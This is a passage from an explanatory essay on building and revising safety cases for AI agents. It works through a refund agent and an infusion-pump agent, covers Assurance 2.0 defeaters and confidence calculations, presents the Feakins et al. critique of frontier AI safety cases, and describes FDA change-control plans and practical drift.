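Other developers have made comparable commitments. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's plan at the time was for internal governance bodies to review and approve a response when a model reached an alert threshold. Both commitments assign responsibility for an argument or a decision, but the quoted wording sets no numerical limit on failures.

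Outside reviewers can make a safety case less dependent on the developer's own staff and deadlines. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes an agreement that gives staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" at Anthropic, though Anthropic's employees may not share information about model architectures with them. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

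## Deciding whether the guarantee is enough for a deployment

The shop now has a certificate for version 8, a payment block, a monitor and a fallback, and someone has to decide whether version 8 may serve customers. If that person starts from the test results, they may end up tolerating whatever harm the tests could not rule out. For example, a review of 1,000 decisions without a disclosure supports a limit of three disclosures a day, and a manager who sees that figure first may come to accept it. A better order starts with the harm:

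1. Fix the harm that the owner can tolerate, as a number of events or a sum of money over a period.
2. Derive the claim that the safety case needs, with its rates, cases and dates.
3. Set the guarantee beside the claim.
4. List the parts of the claim that the guarantee does not cover.
5. Assign each gap to another measure, or leave it open and name the person who accepts it.
6. Deploy, deploy within limits, gather more evidence or refuse. For any approval, write down in advance what would withdraw it.

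The final decision depends on how much harm the remaining gaps in the evidence could allow. The shop can deploy fully if none of them could push the harm over the limit. If the harm grows with the number of requests, a small release may be acceptable. If the shop can get the missing evidence without putting anyone at risk, it should do so before deploying. Otherwise, it should not deploy.

### The refund agent

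The shop's owner tolerates 30,000 euros of wrong payments on an average day and three disclosures a month, which is 1 request in 10,000. The claim is therefore that from June to August, version 8 decides at most 15% of requests wrongly, pays at most 200 euros at a time and discloses data on fewer than 1 request in 10,000. The owner also wants at most a 5% chance of approving a version that exceeds either limit.

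The certificate of non-degradation covers only the comparison with version 7, so the shop also needs a figure for version 7 itself and a separate test for disclosures. With an error probability of 5% for each of the three, the total can reach 15%. To keep the total at 5%, the shop can give each a third of it, but then it needs more data:

| Evidence | Sample at 5% each | Sample at 5% in total |
|---|---|---|
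| Version 7 is right on at least 86% of requests | 1,000 reviewed decisions | 1,300 reviewed decisions |
| Version 8 is at most one point less accurate | 6,200 pairs | 8,800 pairs |
| Version 8 discloses data on fewer than 1 request in 10,000 | 37,500 clean replies | 51,000 clean replies |

The figures assume that version 7 again gets 90% right in the review, that the two versions are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of requests, and that the software searching for disclosures catches 80% of them. The second row also uses a normal approximation.

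Both tests of version 8 can run in shadow mode on the same traffic, so the whole process takes 51 days. Even a good candidate might fail. If version 8 is as accurate as version 7 and discloses data on 1 request in 100,000, it has an 80% chance of passing the accuracy test and a 66% chance of passing the disclosure test, but only about a 50% chance of passing both. The shop should write the code that restricts the agent to the logged-in account's records before it starts testing. If that code lowers the disclosure rate to 1 in a million, the chance of passing the disclosure test rises to 96%.

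Some gaps remain after both tests:

| Gap | Measure | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests may change after the test | Staff review 50 decisions a day, and the payment block limits each loss | Up to 200,000 euros a day if every decision is wrong |
| Shadow mode tests only the first reply in a conversation | Staged release | A few disclosures in later replies |
| Staff may misjudge decisions | Other staff rejudge a sample without seeing the agent's explanations | Mistakes that both groups make |
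| Someone may log in with a stolen password | None in the agent | The owner accepts this risk or pays for stronger login checks |

On this evidence, the shop can reasonably deploy version 8 within limits. It gives version 8 a tenth of the requests for two weeks, then half of them for four weeks, and then all of them. It sets the conditions for withdrawal before the first stage:

- one confirmed disclosure in the first stage, or four in the second,
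- a staff review in which the upper limit on wrong decisions exceeds 15%,
- any change to the agent's instructions, its underlying model or the order database,
- the end of August, unless the shop has renewed the case.

The first stage covers 1,400 requests. If version 8 discloses data on 1 request in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate, there is a 75% chance of at least one disclosure during this stage. At exactly the permitted rate, the chance is 13%, so the shop would sometimes withdraw an acceptable version. This does little harm, because version 7 can take over. In the second stage, which covers 14,000 requests, the chance of four or more disclosures is about 5% at the permitted rate and nearly 100% at ten times that rate. These figures assume that the shop notices every disclosure.

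Whether three disclosures a month is a defensible limit is a separate question. A shop that sells medicines might allow far fewer, and would then need a larger test or stronger access controls.

### The infusion pump

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to set the dose on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins at a set rate. The agent sets the dose 1,000 times a day and agrees with experienced clinicians 90% of the time, and its new version has the same certificate as the refund agent's. The hospital decides it can tolerate one death or permanent injury from a wrong dose in 100 years. At 365,000 doses a year, the agent may cause such harm on at most 1 dose in 36.5 million.

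The certificate allows the new version to set ten more wrong doses a day than the old one, or 3,650 more a year. Those extra errors would stay within the hospital's limit only if fewer than 1 in 365,000 of them did serious harm. The certificate doesn't measure how often errors do serious harm, because it counts a harmless rounding error and a fatal overdose equally.

Under the 3/n rule, the hospital would need to give about 110 million doses without serious harm to show the required rate directly, which would take 300 years. A hundred hospitals could give that many in three years, but their patients would bear the risk of the test. The manufacturer would also have to leave the agent unchanged for those three years.

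A simulator running on 100 computers, each handling one dose a second, could supply 110 million virtual patients in about two weeks. The hospital would then have to show that the total variation distance between virtual and real patients is well below 1 in 36.5 million. If one real patient in a million has a condition that the simulator omits, and the agent gives all such patients a fatal dose, the true rate of fatal doses is 36 times the limit even though the simulated test found no failures.

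Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to place little trust in the AI component and to guard it with simpler, conventionally engineered software. For the pump, the guard could be a short program that blocks any dose above a maximum for the drug and the patient's weight. Experts can have good reason to believe that such a program contains no faults, and under conservative Bayesian inference that belief reduces the testing it needs. They also describe a method they call bootstrapping, in which a manufacturer first seeks enough confidence to run a few copies for one year, then uses that year's experience to support running more copies the next year.

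Suppose the experts are 95% sure that the guard has no faults, and the hospital wants a 99% chance that it will handle the next year's 365,000 doses without failing. With the least favourable prior, about 515,000 tests without a failure are enough. Ordinary software can run that many tests quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply to AI components.

The hospital might then try to combine the protections by multiplying their failure rates. If 100,000 simulated doses include no dangerous one, the agent's rate of dangerous doses is at most 3 in 100,000, which is about 1,100 times the allowed rate. A nurse who catches 90% of dangerous doses would reduce that factor to 110, so the guard could let through at most 1 in 110 of the dangerous doses that the nurse misses. The hospital could show this by planting about 330 errors, if the guard stopped all of them.

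The nurse and the guard can miss the same doses. A dose may be normal for a patient's weight but fatal because their kidneys are failing. If the chart doesn't mention the kidneys, the nurse and the guard will both accept the dose. If only 1 in 100 dangerous doses were of this kind and the agent's rate of dangerous doses were at the bound of 3 in 100,000, serious harm would still occur at 11 times the permitted rate.

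Withdrawing the system is also harder than it is for refunds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act physically, notes that no way of stopping is safe in every situation, since a robot that halts while bearing a load can cause an accident. Stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure could kill the patient, so the hospital needs a separate argument that its fallback is safe.

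On this evidence, the hospital should not let the agent set doses. It can run the agent in shadow mode while clinicians set every dose, and examine the cases where the agent and clinicians disagree. This may reveal kinds of patients missing from the simulator, but it won't provide data on 110 million doses.

### How reviewers challenge the argument

Both decisions depend on arguments that could be wrong even if every test result is correct. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in such an argument might still be false. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing these arguments, makes the search for defeaters part of the review.

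In Assurance 2.0, each step of the argument derives a claim from one or more subclaims. A sideclaim records the conditions under which the step is valid. For the refund agent, one subclaim is that staff found 900 of 1,000 decisions correct, and the claim is that the agent is right on at least 86% of requests. The sideclaim is that the 1,000 decisions were a random sample of the agent's work. A reviewer might object that the staff took them all from weekday mornings, when few customers write about missing parcels.

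The engineers can answer with a list of randomly drawn order numbers. The reviewer can then challenge the answer, perhaps because staff skipped orders with incomplete files. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record several levels of such challenges. The method also supports eliminative argumentation, in which the developer argues for a claim by refuting the reasons why it could be false. The strength of that argument depends on how thorough the search for those reasons was.

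*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses an argument from four perspectives: its logical soundness, its probability, its resistance to challenge and its residual risks. The goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. The developer must either answer each defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) or show that the residual doubt poses negligible risk.

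The stolen password could be treated as a residual doubt in the refund case if logins with stolen passwords are rare enough. The unknown kidney condition in the pump case does not qualify, because a reviewer can describe how it would lead to a death and the hospital has no evidence that it is rare enough.

### Putting a number on confidence

The refund claim is about a probability, a disclosure rate below 1 in 10,000. An assessor's confidence that the claim is true is a separate probability. That confidence depends on doubts about the staff, the software and the sample as well as on chance variation in the test, so an error probability of 5% does not mean that the assessor should be 95% confident.

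Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two ways of calculating confidence in a whole argument, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they consider both too pessimistic for general use. The more obvious method is to multiply the confidence in each part, so twenty independent parts at 95% each give 36%. The more cautious method, for parts that may be dependent, is to add up the doubts, so twenty doubts of 5% leave no confidence. Both methods produce low figures for any large argument and largely ignore how its parts fit together.

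Their new method treats each part according to its role. Suppose testing gives an assessor 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an independent analysis of the program text gives 90%. The two doubts are 5% and 10%, and their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But the assessor may be only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. Multiplying by that figure reduces the result to about 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone.

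The calculation helps engineers decide where to spend effort. If they raise confidence in testing from 95% to 99%, the overall figure rises only from 89.5% to 89.9%. If they instead raise confidence in the sideclaim from 90% to 99%, the overall figure rises to 98.5%.

When the parts cover separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average. In their example, one hazard carries 60% of the risk, another carries 30% and everything else carries 10%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in these three parts gives an average of 90.5%, and 99% confidence in the sideclaim reduces it to 89.6%. For a chain in which every step must work, such as detecting an attack and then withdrawing the system in time, the older calculations can still be right.

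A weighted average can hide a missing argument. If payments account for 90% of the refund agent's risk and disclosures for 10%, then 99% confidence about payments and none about disclosures averages 89%. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by checking the logic first. An argument with no support for one of its subclaims fails that check, whatever the average.

Critics of quantification, including Graydon and Holloway, think it conveys false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a historical example on each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the number as an additional check, and give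 more weight to the argument's logic and to efforts to challenge it. In the pump case, a figure of 89.5% would be almost useless to the hospital, which could not tell from it whether the remaining 10.5% concerned paperwork or fatal doses.

### Criticism of frontier safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to how researchers have adapted safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these researchers, including Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues, justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if the methods behind it are also adopted, and they find several of those methods missing.

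Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of frontier AI safety cases. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system leaves service. Frontier AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because they could not find a serious problem. By contrast, Feakins and colleagues regard aircraft as safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and see test flights as only one part of the evidence.

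Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards thin. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only above the threshold that Clymer and colleagues set for a catastrophe, which is billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. In a template for arguing that a model can't carry out new kinds of cyberattack, they found evidence offered for a claim with no argument connecting the two. Weaknesses like these can lead to "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision the developer has already made.

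Clymer and colleagues could answer that they chose to study deployment decisions and noted that their framework could extend to training. Hilton and colleagues, who are also criticized, discuss steps during development and propose a separate case for pretraining. Feakins and colleagues think separate cases break up a process whose stages affect one another. But a separate case lets a reviewer stop a dangerous training run before the model is finished. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs address part of the criticism.

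The people Feakins and colleagues criticise have a stronger reply, which is that large models differ from aircraft. An engineer can predict much of an engine's behaviour from its materials and design. Nobody can predict a large model's behaviour from its training data in the same way, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from other industries to be hard to apply to frontier AI. They also accept that the people they criticise evaluate models rigorously and do not set out to produce paperwork.

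The complaint about missing arguments is easier to answer, because a performance guarantee can supply the kind of step that Feakins and colleagues found missing. In the refund case, Hoeffding's inequality and its assumptions connect the 900 correct decisions to a limit on the error rate.

Their own proposal starts with the developer trying to eliminate each hazard and reduce those that remain. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For the refund agent, the developer would first ask why it can load other customers' records, and only then measure how often it discloses them. In the UK, the owner must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained.

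This rule helps less with the largest harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the expected harm infinite, and offer the rule as a way to ease the problem. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion to reducing it, so an owner following the rule could never stop. The hospital avoids this by setting a tolerable rate first. A frontier developer would have to do the same, and justify the rate to the people who bear the risk.

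### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets medical device manufacturers agree with it in advance on a rule for future updates. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer can make such a change without a new submission if it follows a predetermined change control plan that FDA has authorised.

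FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) applies to devices that use AI, including those that update themselves automatically. A plan should have three parts:

- A description of the modifications lists the planned changes and the performance expected of them.
- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and install the update.
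- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

FDA reissued this guidance under the same title in August 2025, and the final version is in effect in 2026. The guidance is not legally binding, although the provisions of the Act are. FDA's broader guidance for all devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, was still a draft in May 2026. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the AI guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

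A manufacturer does not have to install a planned update. But if it installs a significant change that fails the agreed criteria or lies outside the plan, that change probably needed a new submission. FDA would then generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it. The infusion pump's manufacturer should expect close attention, since FDA especially encourages early discussion of plans for high-risk and life-supporting devices.

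The performance criteria in a plan do not necessarily guarantee performance. Suppose a manufacturer may install any update that is correct on at least 90% of 500 test images. If it proposes ten updates, each with a true accuracy of 89%, and tests each on 500 new images, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%.

The manufacturer can turn the criterion into a guarantee with a 5% error probability by requiring at least 462 correct images out of 500, or 92.4%. The update with 89% accuracy would then pass less than 1% of the time. A plan that permits many updates also needs a limit on the total error probability across the series, and a comparison with a fixed version to prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance over successive updates.

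The Act contains a partial safeguard against bio-creep. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. But once FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission, that version can serve as the standard, so performance could still decline gradually over several submissions.

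A formal guarantee would serve as the acceptance criterion in a plan. The plan would add a list of permitted changes, an outside reviewer, information for users and a penalty for ignoring the result, none of which the guarantee provides.

### Revising the case

A safety case can become false even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the shop raises its payment limit from 200 to 300 euros and nothing goes wrong. The safety case allows 150 wrong decisions a day, which could now cost 45,000 euros instead of 30,000. To stay within the owner's limit, the agent could be wrong on at most 10% of requests, but the evidence supports only an upper bound of 15%.

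*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes this kind of change as practical drift. People relax a protection to improve performance, and each month without an accident makes the new practice seem safe. In the paper's example, a neural network helps an aircraft steer itself along a runway. To free the runway sooner, the operators could let the aircraft stray further from the centre line before the network switches off.

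Denney and Pai connect the safety case to measurements called safety indicators. Each indicator sets a threshold for a quantity over a given amount of use, such as at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. If 10% of operations are at dusk on a wet runway, the indicator for those conditions covers 100,000 operations.

Counting accidents reveals little because they are so rare, so Denney and Pai also measure how often individual protections fail. The refund shop could count how often the access code blocks the agent's attempts to load another customer's records. A sudden increase would be a reason to reopen the safety case before any data leaks.

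*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications use another company's model, which that company may update without notice. If the supplier updates the refund agent's model, the shop no longer runs the version it tested. The shop can ask the supplier to keep the old model available, and it should treat the new one as a candidate.

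Lee and colleagues propose software that updates a safety case with each new test or monitoring result, a validator that outside assessors use to check the case, and a registry that preserves approved versions. These tools would make outdated evidence easier to find. Someone must still judge whether the argument remains valid, since software could insert last week's accuracy figure without detecting that the staff had applied an old return policy.

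To revise a case, the shop traces the change to the claims it affects and repeats the evidence for those claims:

| Change | What it affects | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Version 9 replaces version 8 | Accuracy and disclosures | Repeats both tests and compares version 9 with versions 7 and 8 |
| The return period falls from 30 days to 14 | Correct answers, and the fallback | Corrects the agent, then reviews and tests it under the new rule |
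| The payment limit rises to 300 euros | The limit on daily losses | Restores the old limit or shows an error rate of at most 10% |
| The supplier changes the model | All test results for the agent | Returns to the old model or tests the new one as a candidate |

A revision may also be needed simply because time has passed. Suppose version 8 has handled 92,000 requests by the time its approval expires, and the shop has noticed every disclosure. With four disclosures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is just under 1 in 10,000, so the shop can renew the claim for similar requests. With five, the upper limit is 1.14 in 10,000, so the shop must gather more evidence or return the requests to version 7, even though the observed rate is only about half the permitted rate.
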